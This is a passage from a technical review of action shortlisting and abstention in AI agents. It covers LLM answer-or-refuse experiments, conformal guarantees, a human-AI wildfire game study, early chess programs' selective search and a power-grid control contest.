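so the model should answer only if it is more than 89% confident. With 8 points for a correct answer and a loss of 1 for a wrong one, the threshold is 11%. Each question had four options, and even a random guess is right 25% of the time, so the model should always answer.

The models adjusted their behaviour in the right direction, but far too little. In an extreme version, a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always at least as good as answering, yet three models from 2024 refused only 6%, 7% and 42% of difficult graduate-level science questions. They also refused up to 6% of questions when a guess had a positive expected value.

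The models could do the arithmetic. When the researchers replaced the questions with a bare gamble on four boxes, the models refused at least 93% of the time in the same extreme version. In samples of 100 outputs, the models calculated expected values 95 times for the gamble but 4 times for the science questions. One model estimated its confidence at 95% and still refused because of the 8-point penalty, although answering had an expected value of 0.55 points.

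Splitting the task into three calls to the model improved the results. In the first call the model answers the question, in the second it states its confidence, and in the third it decides whether to submit the answer. The table shows average scores for six models with a reward of 1 and a penalty of 8, on a scale where answering everything correctly scores 1.

| Questions | Scoring not mentioned | Scoring stated | Three separate calls |
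|---|---|---|---|
| General exams (MMLU) | −0.41 | −0.36 | 0.01 |
| Medical exams (MedQA) | −0.62 | −0.57 | −0.16 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | −3.66 | −3.47 | −1.31 |

An agent that refused every question would score 0, so even with separate calls, the average model did worse than that on two of the three sets and only marginally better on the third. These are older models, and newer ones may do better, although two early reasoning models still benefited from separate calls.

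The remaining problem is likely to be overconfidence. If answers with a stated confidence of 95% are right only 70% of the time, a threshold of 89% lets through answers that lose 1.7 points each on average. A designer could detect this by testing the model on held-out questions, then set the threshold from the measured error rate, as conformal methods do, instead of from the stated confidence.

Acharya, Al Amin and Qin (2026), in *Structure Before Intelligence*, take the decision away from the language model. They study automated scientific analyses that may run without errors and still produce wrong results. A fixed program estimates the probability that each result is invalid and can release it, withhold it, run further checks or attempt a repair. They set the cost of releasing an invalid result at 150 and that of failing to deliver a valid one at 30. An invalid release incurs both costs,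 so releasing beats withholding when

$$(150 + 30)\,p < 30,$$

which means when $p$ is below 1/6.

The program scores a check or repair only if there are enough labelled records of how well it has worked before. Otherwise, it abstains instead of taking that action. It therefore shortlists actions by the amount of evidence rather than by confidence, which directly addresses ambiguity caused by missing data.

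The researchers injected faults into two small workflows and tested several release rules on 60 cases, each with two requested results.

| Release rule | Valid results delivered, of 120 | Invalid results released | Extra checks run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 83 | 37 | 0 |
| Check everything | 112 | 0 | 359 |
| Risk model with history | 100 | 0 | 248 |
| Random checks | 101 | 3 | 251 |
| Risk model without history | 51 | 0 | 235 |

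"History" means information about the earlier steps that a result depends on. Without this information, the risk model was so cautious on one workflow that it delivered 2 of 60 results and withheld all 20 fault-free ones. An agent can therefore have a low rate of harm simply because it does very little.

Most of the safety comes from the checks themselves. The risk model with history needed 31% fewer checks than checking everything, but about the same number of random checks did almost as well, and the difference of three invalid results could be due to chance. None of the 106 results that the risk model released were invalid, but that is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%. Letting a language model choose the repairs from a menu brought no measurable benefit. Acharya and colleagues state that conformal guarantees don't apply to their risk model, because its data come from artificial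 faults and from episodes that depend on the program's choices.

### Average guarantees and ambiguous states

Conformal guarantees are averages over all states, so they can hide failures in ambiguous ones, just as the average blunder rates in the chess experiment could. If 10% of states are ambiguous, a shortlist can miss the expert's action in 82% of those and 2% of the rest, and still meet the promised overall miss rate of 10%. A gap-based set makes this less likely than a fixed K does, because it grows when confidence is spread out, but the problem can still occur. A designer can calibrate ambiguous states separately if the held-out data contains enough of them.

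The guarantee also applies to one decision at a time. If each shortlist has an independent 10% chance of missing the expert's action, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten shortlists will miss it. To reduce that chance to 10%, the designer needs an error rate of about 1% per decision, which requires at least 99 held-out cases and much longer shortlists.

The new cases must also resemble the held-out ones. As in imitation learning, an agent that acts repeatedly can violate this assumption through its own choices. Prinster and colleagues correct for changes in the policy but assume that the situations the policy faces stay the same. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) instead adjusts a robot's level of caution as errors occur. This controls the error rate over time, even if conditions change, provided that some level of caution reliably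 brings errors below the target. However, the robot becomes more careful only after making mistakes, so the method does not protect against a fatal first mistake.

Another weakness of Conformal Arbitrage is that it measures loss by the guardian's own scores, so it can miss errors in those scores. Suppose that e, the action with the lowest predicted risk in the five-action example, has a true risk of 0.50 instead of 0.02. With a gap of 0.26, e is not on the shortlist and the agent takes b, which has a true risk of 0.12 and a measured loss of 0.10. If a stricter budget widens the gap to 0.32, e joins the shortlist and the agent takes it. The measured loss falls to zero, but the true risk rises to 0.50. To detect this, the designer has to calibrate on the actual outcomes of the agent's choices. Loss measured this way can rise as the shortlist grows, so the designer needs a method like that of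 Prinster and colleagues instead of ordinary conformal risk control.

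## Experiments with people choosing from a shortlist

In some systems, a machine draws up the shortlist and a person, instead of a risk model, makes the final choice, so the length of the list determines how much say the person has. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tested this arrangement with 1,600 people who played a firefighting game. A conference on AI and statistics published the study in 2026.

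### The wildfire game

The game takes place on a map of 100 forest tiles, each healthy, burning or burnt. At every step, the player puts out one burning tile, and the fire then spreads at random. Each burning tile ignites each healthy neighbour with a probability that ranges from 10% for a neighbour with one tree to 90% for one with nine. A five-tree tile with two burning neighbours therefore catches fire with probability 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. A tile burns for three steps unless the player puts it out. The game ends when nothing is burning, and the score is the number of healthy tiles left.

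The AI is a network trained by Q-learning on 150,000 simulated games. It estimates the long-run value of putting out each burning tile. Players see the whole map but can click only on the tiles that the AI rates highest.

### The margin

The system keeps every action whose value is close enough to the best one. Let $\tilde{q}(a)$ be the AI's value for action $a$, rescaled in each state so that the best action scores 1 and the worst scores 0. The shortlist contains the best action and every other action for which

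$$\tilde{q}(a) + W \ge 1 - \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the margin and $W$ is a small random number that the system draws afresh at each step. It is the absolute value of a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$ = 0.01.

The AI values each burning tile at minus the number of further tiles it expects to lose. Suppose five tiles are burning, with values of −20, −21, −23, −28 and −40. After rescaling, the values are 1, 0.95, 0.85, 0.60 and 0. With a margin of 0.10 the player can choose between two tiles, with 0.20 between three, and with 1 between all five. With a margin of 0, the system nearly always leaves only the best tile, so the AI is in effect playing by itself.

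Apart from the rescaling and the noise, this is the score gap that Overman and Bayati use. Because of the rescaling, a tile that no sensible player would pick can change how many tiles the player gets to choose from. If the worst tile in the example were not burning, the other four values would become 1, 0.875, 0.625 and 0, and a margin of 0.10 would almost always leave one tile instead of two.

The noise makes it easier to search for the best margin, because results at one margin give some information about results at nearby margins. The second tile is shortlisted about 5% of the time at a margin of 0.03, 32% at 0.04, 62% at 0.045 and always from 0.05 upwards. Without the noise, it would join the list abruptly as the margin passed 0.05, and the average score might jump at the same point.

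Straitouri and colleagues prove this for any number of actions. If the margin changes from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon'$, the probabilities of the possible shortlists change by a total of at most

$$\frac{2\sqrt{2}}{\sigma\sqrt{\pi}}\,|\varepsilon - \varepsilon'|,$$

which is about 160 times the change in the margin when $\sigma$ = 0.01. They derive a similar limit for the average reward, but it is far too loose to use. By that limit, changing the margin by 0.001 could change the average reward by 1,600 tiles, on a map that has 100. For the search itself they simply assumed a much lower rate of change.

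### Searching for the best margin

A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs and uses the results to guide later choices. Here, each option is a margin, and each trial is a complete game played by a person.

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into two halves.
2. Run some games at the midpoint of each interval and average the results.
3. Drop any interval whose average is so far below the best that it is unlikely to contain the best margin, given the assumed limit on how fast the reward can change.
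4. Halve the remaining intervals and go back to step 2, with four times as many games per interval.

The first round therefore uses four games at 0.25 and four at 0.75, and the second uses 16 games at each of up to four midpoints. Later rounds use most of their games to test margins that already look good.

Straitouri and colleagues prove that the shortfall from the best margin shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/(d+\beta)}$, where $n$ is the number of games, $\beta$ controls how quickly the number of games per interval increases, and $d$ is small when the good margins lie close together. With $d$ = 1 and $\beta$ = 2, halving the bound takes eight times as many games. However, the theorem holds only with a certain probability. Their experiment uses $\beta$ = 2, where the proof's bound on the chance of failure is above 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee at that setting.

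The test on data is more persuasive. For the same number of games, the search came closer to the best margin than a method that spread its games evenly over 100 intervals. But the search drew its results from games that people had already played. One run that found the best margin had a budget of 30,000 games, nearly twice as many as the study collected, so it must have reused some games. The study cost £5,280, or 33 pence a game, so a live search of 30,000 games would cost about £9,900.

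### Results

Each participant played ten games with a mixture of margins. This gave 16,000 games, 400 for each of about 40 margins. Most of the margins lay between 0 and 0.3, because simulated players had done best in that range.

People did best with a margin between 0.08 and 0.12, where their average reward was 29.65% higher than that of people who chose freely and 2.31% higher than the AI's. The reward is minus the number of tiles that catch fire, with later losses slightly discounted, so these percentages are roughly reductions in tiles lost. If people choosing freely lost 50 tiles a game, the AI would lose 36.0 and people with the shortlist 35.2.

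On these figures, the AI alone would achieve about 94% of the improvement that the shortlist gives over unaided people. The shortlist helps mainly by stopping people from choosing options that the AI rates poorly.

The curve starts near the AI's level at a margin of 0, rises slightly to its peak at around 0.1, and ends far lower at a margin of 1, where people choose freely. Compared with the peak, full AI control loses about 2.4% more tiles and full human choice about 42% more. A designer unsure of the right margin for this game would do much better to make it too narrow than too wide. With a weaker AI or more expert players, the opposite could be true.

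### How certain is the 2%?

A margin of 0 is nearly the same as letting the AI play, so the best margin is bound to do about as well as the AI or better. Evidence is still needed that people add something. Straitouri and colleagues report a p-value of 0.01. If that value is for the comparison with the AI, the 95% interval for the 2.31% is about 0.6% to 4.1%.

That interval is probably too optimistic. The researchers seem to have picked the best margin and measured its advantage on the same games, which can overstate the advantage. They grouped neighbouring margins in fives, which gives about six groups between 0 and 0.3. The simplest correction for picking the best of six multiplies the p-value by six, to 0.06. This correction is harsh because neighbouring groups should give similar results. Several margins also did better than the AI, which makes pure luck less likely. The advantage is probably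 real but smaller than 2.31%.

If the true advantage is as large as the estimate, a repeat with about 2,400 new games at a single margin would have an 80% chance of detecting it and would cost only about £800.

The study also doesn't test an agent that picks at random from the same shortlist, a comparison that proved useful in the chess experiment. If such an agent did as well as the human players, their judgement would be adding nothing. Testing the agent wouldn't require any participants.

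### Why a person might add something

The usual reason for involving a person is that they have information the system lacks. In Straitouri and colleagues' model, the person observes the full state, while the system receives only a simplified version. Their example is a doctor who has talked to the patient. An officer managing a real fire might likewise know that one crew is exhausted.

This explanation doesn't obviously apply to the game, where the AI receives the full state and the player has no private information about it. A more likely explanation is that the AI's estimates contain errors and people make different ones. Suppose the AI rates two tiles almost equally and its first choice is the better one 55% of the time. A player who picks the better tile 60% of the time then improves the result. If the AI rates one tile far above the other and is right 95% of the time, even a player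 who is right 80% of the time makes the result worse.

So a player who is much weaker than the AI overall can still help with close decisions. The best margin is narrow because a wide one also gives the player decisions that the AI would nearly always get right. A machine risk model is likewise most useful where the policy's top few actions are about equally good.

The margin was the same in every state, and Straitouri and colleagues suggest that varying it could improve results. They also acknowledge that a single toy game may not represent real tasks, and that high-stakes uses would require attention to safety and fairness. Both the average and the distribution of results were better in this game, but a better average alone would not rule out a player losing the whole forest more often.

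### Fitting the list to the person

Experiments with one-off questions, such as identifying what a picture shows, support requiring people to choose from the list and varying its length, as the wildfire system does. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2023) reports a study of 2,751 participants, who did better when they had to choose from the list than when they could ignore it. In a randomised trial reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024), people were more accurate with conformal sets, which grow when the model is less certain, than with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often.

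The best shortlist length may also depend on who is choosing. An expert who can weigh up six diagnoses might choose less well when shown only three, while a novice might be overwhelmed by all six. *Adaptively Grouped Contextual Bandits for Heterogeneous Human-AI Decision Making with Conformal Prediction Sets*, a paper from a 2026 machine-learning conference, proposes a method for learning the right length for each person and task. Learning the length separately for every combination of person and task would take too many decisions, so the method reduces the data it needs in two ways.

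The method first pools people with similar backgrounds who face similar tasks, and splits a group when the data show that its members respond differently. It also uses each decision to learn about list lengths that it didn't show. If someone finds the right answer in a list of five, they would presumably also have found it in a list of three that still contained it. If they miss it in a list of three, they would presumably have missed it in a list of five.

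On simulated data and real human decisions, the method gave more effective support than existing methods, especially when data were scarce and people differed a lot. This suggests that no single list length suits everyone, but it doesn't show which lengths suit which people.

The assumption behind the second saving is plausible for people but not certain, because a wrong option can sometimes help someone by reminding them of a distinction they had forgotten. The equivalent assumption always holds for the top-K rule with fixed risk scores, because an action with the lowest predicted risk on a list of five also has the lowest on any shorter list that contains it.

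A designer can adapt the kind of help people get as well as the length of the shortlist. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (2023) describes Modiste, a system that learns which kind of help suits each person. The help can be, for example, a consensus of experts, the output of a language model or the prediction of a classifier. The researchers tested Modiste with 80 people.

### The shortlists people make for themselves

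People also shortlist without a machine's help. A chess player doesn't examine every legal move, and a handball player with the ball has time to think of only a few passes or shots. In 1995, Klein and colleagues asked chess players to name possible moves in a given position, and found that the first moves the players thought of were much better than randomly chosen legal moves.

Johnson and Raab (2003) turned this idea into a theory in *Take The First*. In a familiar situation with no fixed list of actions, good options tend to come to mind first, so people think of only two or three and usually do well to take the first. In an experiment with athletes, strategies that produced fewer options led to better and more consistent decisions.

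Considering more options might not help a player choose better. Suppose the best action is their first idea 60% of the time, their second 25% and their third 10%. A player who considers all three has the best action in mind 95% of the time, but does better than one who always takes their first idea only if they recognise the best action in more than 63% of those cases. The top-K rule involves the same trade-off, but ranks actions by confidence instead of the order in which they come to mind.

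Later work on handball mostly agrees. Raab and Johnson (2007), in *Expertise-Based Differences in Search and Option-Generation Strategies*, followed players of different skill levels for two years and used eye tracking to study how they search for options. In *When to blink and when to think*, a study of 54 players, those who preferred intuition chose faster and better than those who preferred to deliberate. But the experts were also more intuitive, so skill may explain some of the difference.

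The finding about fewer options has the same problem, because the number of options each player considered was not randomly assigned. Weaker players may think of more options because they are unsure, and difficult situations may lead anyone to do so. In either case, longer lists would accompany worse decisions without causing them.

The pattern has exceptions. When players can't see an opponent's body movements and have to anticipate from context alone, thinking of relevant alternatives seems to help. In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, Medvegy, Raab and colleagues (2022) asked chess players for a quick move, then further candidates, and finally their best choice. Weaker players were more vulnerable in tactical positions, where the consequences are immediate. Blunders are also most likely to matter in these positions, so a safety check may be especially useful there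 because first ideas may be least reliable.

These studies support a short list when the first ranking is good, but they don't show how many actions a machine should check for risk. A player who thinks of three passes and then picks one uses much the same knowledge for both steps, so misjudging where a defender is affects both the list and the final choice. A separate risk model may not share the policy's mistakes. A handball player who considers a fifth option may also miss the chance to pass, while a risk model can score 25 chess moves almost at once. Finally, the studies measure how good the chosen action was, but an action that is good on average can still carry a small chance of serious harm.

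The options people think of matter directly for an agent that learns from human behaviour. In *Risk preferences in option generation*, people more inclined to take risks also thought of more risky actions. A policy that imitates such people may give its highest confidence to risky actions, so all three actions on a shortlist could be dangerous. The designer would then need a larger K to include cautious actions, or a reference policy learned from more careful people.

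## Competition records: early chess programs and power-grid controllers

In an open competition, someone else sets the test and every entrant tries to win. This avoids a weakness of many experiments, in which researchers set up the rival methods themselves, as with SafeDAgger in the 2026 chess study. But a competition ranks whole systems, each of which combines many design choices. Two sets of competition results bear on shortlisting. Early chess programs differed in how many moves they examined, and a top-K agent won a 2020 contest for controllers of simulated electricity grids.

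### All moves or only plausible ones

Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) describes two ways for a program to choose a move. A type A program examines every possible move by both sides to a fixed depth, scores the resulting positions, and picks the move that does best against the strongest replies. A type B program examines only the moves that a preliminary test rates as worth exploring, and follows them until the position is quiet enough to score.

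Type A was too slow for the computers of the time. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so looking three moves ahead for each side leads to roughly a billion positions. Even at a microsecond per position, which Shannon called very optimistic, each move would take more than 16 minutes. A program that kept only five moves at every turn would reach 5⁶ = 15,625 positions. Human players are even more selective. In one experiment Shannon cites, a chess master considered 44 positions before choosing a move.

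The preliminary test would give high values to checks, captures and attacks, and low values to most quiet moves. Shannon warned that it should not eliminate moves that only look bad at first sight. For example, a move that leaves a piece where the opponent can take it may be very strong if taking it would be a mistake. His program would therefore have considered every first move of its own and eliminated more moves further ahead. The top-K rule instead eliminates options at the first move, where the agent can't recover from an omission.

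He also suggested choosing at random between moves of nearly equal value. Otherwise, an opponent who has beaten the program once can win again by repeating the same moves. A top-K agent with fixed models has this weakness whatever the value of K.

### How many moves the early programs kept

Between 1959 and 1962, Alan Kotok and four fellow students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote a type B chess program that built on Alex Bernstein's 1957 program. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kotok-McCarthy-Program*, the students' program kept four moves at the first half-move (one player's turn), three at the second, two at the third and fourth, and one at each of the next four. Richard Greenblatt, who later wrote a stronger program, remembered slightly larger numbers in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Richard Greenblatt* (2005). The table shows how many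 lines of play the program would examine under each set of numbers.

| Moves kept at successive half-moves | Lines after four | Lines after eight |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 48 | 48 |
| 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 (Greenblatt's recollection) | 144 | 576 |
| All, with 30 moves each time | 810,000 | About 660 billion |

Greenblatt thought such narrow widths were "incredibly wrong". The Chessprogramming wiki quotes him as saying that a program's first impression of a move contains a lot of noise, which the program cannot correct if it examines only one move. If it examines several and finds a better one, it has removed some of the noise. This is a good argument for K above 1, as long as the second assessment is more accurate than the first.

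Greenblatt also stressed that small mistakes in chess are hard to recover from. Losing a single pawn without compensation leaves a player with drawing chances at best. If a shortlist omits the only sound move in 2% of positions, it has about a 55% chance of doing so at least once in a 40-move game.

Leaving out the opponent's replies causes a different error. Let $f(a,b)$ be the program's score for the position after its move $a$ and the reply $b$, and let $S$ be the set of replies it examines. Then

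$$\min_{b \in S} f(a,b) \;\ge\; \min_{b} f(a,b).$$

A short list of replies can make a move look better than it is at this depth, but never worse. The program picks the move with the highest score, so it tends to pick one whose refutation it has missed. Suppose that all its moves are equally good and that it has a 5% chance of missing the refutation of each. If it considers four first moves, it has a 19% chance of overrating at least one. With 30 first moves, the chance rises to 79%.

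In these programs, the width at the first half-move corresponds to K, because it limits which moves the program can play. The widths at later half-moves affect how accurately the program judges each of those moves. So if programs that examine more moves win more games, the reason may be better risk estimates rather than a longer shortlist.

### Exhaustive search in tournaments

In mid-November 1966, Greenblatt, Eastlake and Crocker began the chess program that became known as Mac Hack, which they describe in *The Greenblatt Chess Program* (1967). According to *Current Chess Programs* (Rushton and Marsland, 1973), Mac Hack listed all the legal moves, ordered them by a plausibility score based on chess heuristics, and searched only a subset of them. Its United States Chess Federation rating was about 1500.

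TECH, a program that James Gillogly wrote as a baseline for other programs, examined every move to a fixed depth and scored the final positions by material alone. Its rating was about 1300, the level of a weak amateur. Mac Hack was rated about 200 points higher, so it should score about 76% against TECH. However, TECH came second in the second US computer championship, ahead of programs with much more sophisticated scoring. Rushton and Marsland concluded that the trade-off between selective search and simple scoring needed more investigation.

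Some programs protected certain moves from the cut. Marsland's program WITA kept all checks and captures, then added other moves by a preliminary score, keeping at least twenty where possible. A second, more detailed score reduced the number further. The designer of a top-K agent could also reserve places on the shortlist for certain kinds of action, whatever their confidence. This works only if the reserved actions don't always have the lowest predicted risk. Asking for help, for instance, always would, so the agent would choose it every time.

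WITA also used something close to the threshold rule, playing the first move whose score exceeded an acceptance value. A 1958 program by Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon had done the same, and if no move was good enough, it played the best one it had found. That is a better fallback than the one in the 2026 chess study, where the threshold rule plays the move with the highest confidence.

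A program can also use a ranking to save work without discarding any moves. Kotok's program included alpha-beta pruning, which stops examining a move once it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one already available. This gives the same result as searching the whole tree, and saves the most work when the program examines the best moves first. With 30 legal moves and six half-moves, ideal ordering reduces the number of final positions from 729 million to about 54,000. Examining every move therefore required much less computation than Shannon's estimate suggests.

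The threshold rule can save work in the same way. An agent that checks actions in order of confidence and takes the first whose predicted risk is within the limit gets the same result as if it had checked them all. Under the top-K rule, the agent has to check the whole list, since the last action could have the lowest risk.

### Why Chess 4.0 examined every move

The most successful tournament program of the early 1970s was Chess, by David Slate and Larry Atkin at Northwestern University. Slate and Atkin (1988), in *Chess 4.5*, report that versions of the program won the US computer championship every year from 1970 to 1973 and again in 1975. Up to version 3.6, it was a type B program that searched only the best n moves, with n depending on the depth. They rewrote it completely in 1973, and from version 4.0 it searched every move.

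Slate and Atkin replaced their old program mostly for engineering reasons, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)*, which quotes them at length. Early success and yearly tournament preparation had left them with design decisions they regretted and code that was almost impossible to maintain. Version 3.6 had never lost the championship, but they decided not to enter it again because they wanted to test something new. Historians of computer chess often criticise selective programs for leaving good moves off the shortlist, but Slate and Atkin did not give this as their main reason.

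The program's championship results don't show whether the shortlist weakened its play either. It won three championships with a shortlist, then won again after a rewrite that made it examine every move. In the first world championship, in 1974, version 4.0 lost to a program called Chaos and finished second. Version 4.6 won the second, in 1977. The rewrite changed much more than the number of moves examined, so even a sudden improvement would not have shown that the shortlist had weakened the earlier versions.

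The same problem affects a match, begun in late 1966, between Kotok's program and a Soviet one. The Soviet program won 3–1 on slower hardware, but four games between two entirely different programs give little evidence about how many moves to keep.

Later practice is slightly better evidence, because many programmers reached the same design. By the mid-1980s, chess programs generally examined every move in the first few layers and became selective only further ahead, which was close to Shannon's proposal. This suggests that when checking an action takes little compute and is fairly accurate, it is better to consider every possible first action. In the chess agent with a learned blunder model, checking a move takes little compute but is not fairly accurate.

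### A shortlist of 100 switching actions

The 2020 contest, Learning to Run a Power Network, was part of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Entrants controlled simulated grids in five-minute steps. If a line carries more than its maximum current for three steps, it disconnects automatically and stays out for an hour. Its current then shifts to other lines, which may overload in turn. A run ends early if the grid splits into separate parts or can't meet some consumers' demand.

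A controller can adjust power plants, but rewiring a substation is usually cheaper. Each substation has two busbars, conductors that join the equipment connected to them, and every line, plant or consumer there connects to one of the two. A substation with ten connections has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible arrangements, but only 512 are electrically distinct, because swapping the two busbars doesn't change the circuit. A designer who didn't remove the duplicates would waste places on a shortlist.

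The contest had two tracks. In the robustness track, the grid had 36 substations and 59 lines, and an attacker disconnected lines at unexpected times every day. The controller could choose from 66,918 switching actions. In the adaptability track, the grid had 118 substations and 186 lines, with over 70,000 actions, and the controller had to cope with different amounts of renewable energy.

At each step, the winning controller of Zhou and colleagues did the following:

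1. A policy network gave every switching action a probability, and the controller kept the 100 most probable. In the robustness track, this was about 0.15% of the total.
2. A simulator calculated what each of the 100 would do one step ahead, and the controller removed those that broke the grid's rules, for example by cutting off consumers.
3. Of the remaining actions, it took the one with the lowest risk, which is the largest ratio of current to capacity on any line.

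Zhou and colleagues considered using another neural network to estimate the long-run value of the resulting state, as similar methods do. They used the line load instead because it needs no learned approximation and one unresolved overload tends to cause others.

The measure ignores every line except the most heavily loaded. Suppose a grid has three lines of equal capacity and the controller can choose between two actions:

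| Action | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| y | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The controller takes y. If an attack then disconnects line 1 and its current moves to the other two lines, they have to carry 2.61 units with a combined capacity of 2, so at least one overloads. After x, they would have to carry only 1.72. The simulator can't predict this overload, because it simulates only one step ahead and the attack hasn't happened yet. The policy can help if it has learned not to propose actions like y.

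### Training a policy to write good shortlists

The usual way to train a network is to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the result. This doesn't work here because a small change in the probabilities normally leaves the same 100 actions on the shortlist, so the result doesn't change. When an action does join or leave the list, the result may change abruptly. The method would also need to calculate how the simulator's output responds to small changes, which is often impossible.

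Zhou and colleagues therefore used evolution strategies, which need only the final score. They made $n$ copies of the policy's parameters $\theta$, added random noise $\sigma\epsilon_i$ to each copy, and ran the complete controller with every copy. If copy $i$ earned a total reward $r_i$, the update was

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\epsilon_i,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. For example, suppose that the policy has one parameter, that $\sigma$ = 0.1, and that there are two copies with $\epsilon$ = 1 and $\epsilon$ = −1. If they earn rewards of 12 and 8, the sum is 4 and the factor multiplying $\alpha$ is 4/0.2 = 20. With $\alpha$ = 0.001, the parameter rises by 0.02, towards the copy that did better.

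The method is simple but needs a lot of simulation. Each update used 10,000 runs and took about an hour on 500 processors. The controller needed about a hundred updates to reach its best results, for a total of about a million runs and 50,000 processor-hours.

Training the policy this way also changes what its confidences mean. The reward depends on which actions are among the 100 but not on their order, so training doesn't teach the policy to rank the best action first instead of ninetieth. Reducing K from 100 to 3 after training, to make the controller more cautious, might therefore leave three almost arbitrary actions.

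### What happened when K changed

Zhou and colleagues trained the controller with shortlists of several lengths (K). With K = 1, it performed about as well as earlier reinforcement learning methods. Performance rose steadily as K grew, and they do not report a decline at any length.

Zhou and colleagues ran a second test to check whether the improvement came simply from examining more actions. They evaluated the policies trained with different shortlist lengths, K, using K = 100 for all of them. Those trained with longer shortlists still did better. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the policy learns to propose better candidates, so the controller can choose better actions with the same number of simulations.

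This is probably part of the explanation, but the comparison favours policies trained with long shortlists. A policy trained with K = 1 has learned only which action to put first. When the researchers evaluate it with K = 100, the other 99 places go to actions whose order never affected its training. It may have learned as much about the grid as the other policies but been tested on a task it wasn't trained for. Evaluating every policy at several values of K, including the one it was trained with, would distinguish the two explanations.

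The steady rise differs from the chess results, where five moves did no better than three. One reason is that a grid offers thousands of times as many actions, so even 100 candidates are a small fraction of them. Another is that the controller uses a simulator, whereas the chess agent uses a learned risk model.

### Why a simulator tolerates a larger K

A learned risk model is least reliable for actions that are rare in its training data, and a larger K often adds such actions to the shortlist. A grid simulator calculates currents from the physics of the network, so it can handle an untried switching action as well as a common one. A longer shortlist therefore doesn't by itself make the simulator's estimates less accurate.

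The size of the errors also matters more as K grows. Suppose all 100 candidates would actually load the busiest line to 1.05, an overload. If each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the lowest of the 100 will average about 1.02, so the controller will usually still detect the overload. If the standard deviation is 0.10, the lowest will average about 0.80, and the overloaded grid will look safe.

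Zhou and colleagues note that the simulator's predictions can differ from what actually happens. However, many of these errors will be similar for all candidate actions. If the simulator underestimates the next step's demand by 5%, it will probably underestimate most line loads by a similar amount. This could mislead a controller that uses a fixed limit, but it hardly changes which action has the lowest predicted risk.

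A simulator offers much less protection against harms that appear beyond the period it simulates or that the risk formula leaves out. In the example with x and y, the controller would make the more fragile choice even if the simulator predicted every current exactly. A longer shortlist gives the controller more chances to find an action with such harms. The simulator's advantage over a learned risk model is an inference from how the two work, because Zhou and colleagues didn't test a learned model in its place.

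### The contest result

The organisers tested each controller on 24 unseen scenarios that covered every month of the year. Zhou and colleagues finished first in both tracks and report these scores for the top five teams:

| Track | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 59.26 | 46.89 | 44.62 | 43.16 | 41.38 |
| Adaptability | 25.53 | 24.66 | 24.63 | 21.35 | 14.01 |

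The winner of the robustness track led by 12.37 points, which was 26% of the second team's score and more than twice the 5.51-point gap between second and fifth place.

The winner of the adaptability track led by only 0.87 points, or 3.5%, while second and fifth place were 10.65 points apart. With 24 scenarios, a better result in just one could explain the lead, so this win is much weaker evidence that the method was superior.

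Neither win shows which part of the controller was responsible. The controller combined a trained policy, a filter for forbidden actions, a simulator, a risk formula and a lot of computing power, and its rivals may have used some of these too. In their own experiments, Zhou and colleagues also beat three reinforcement learning methods, including one designed for power grids. The result at K = 1 is more informative because it suggests the training method alone gave little advantage and the controller needed several candidates to choose from.

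Two further tests would help identify the source of the benefit. In the first, the controller would keep the same 100 actions, remove the forbidden ones, then take the most probable of the rest. If it did nearly as well, most of the benefit would come from the filter rather than from minimising risk. In the second, it would simulate 100 actions drawn at random. If that did nearly as well, the policy's confidence would add little, and its resource-intensive training would be hard to justify.
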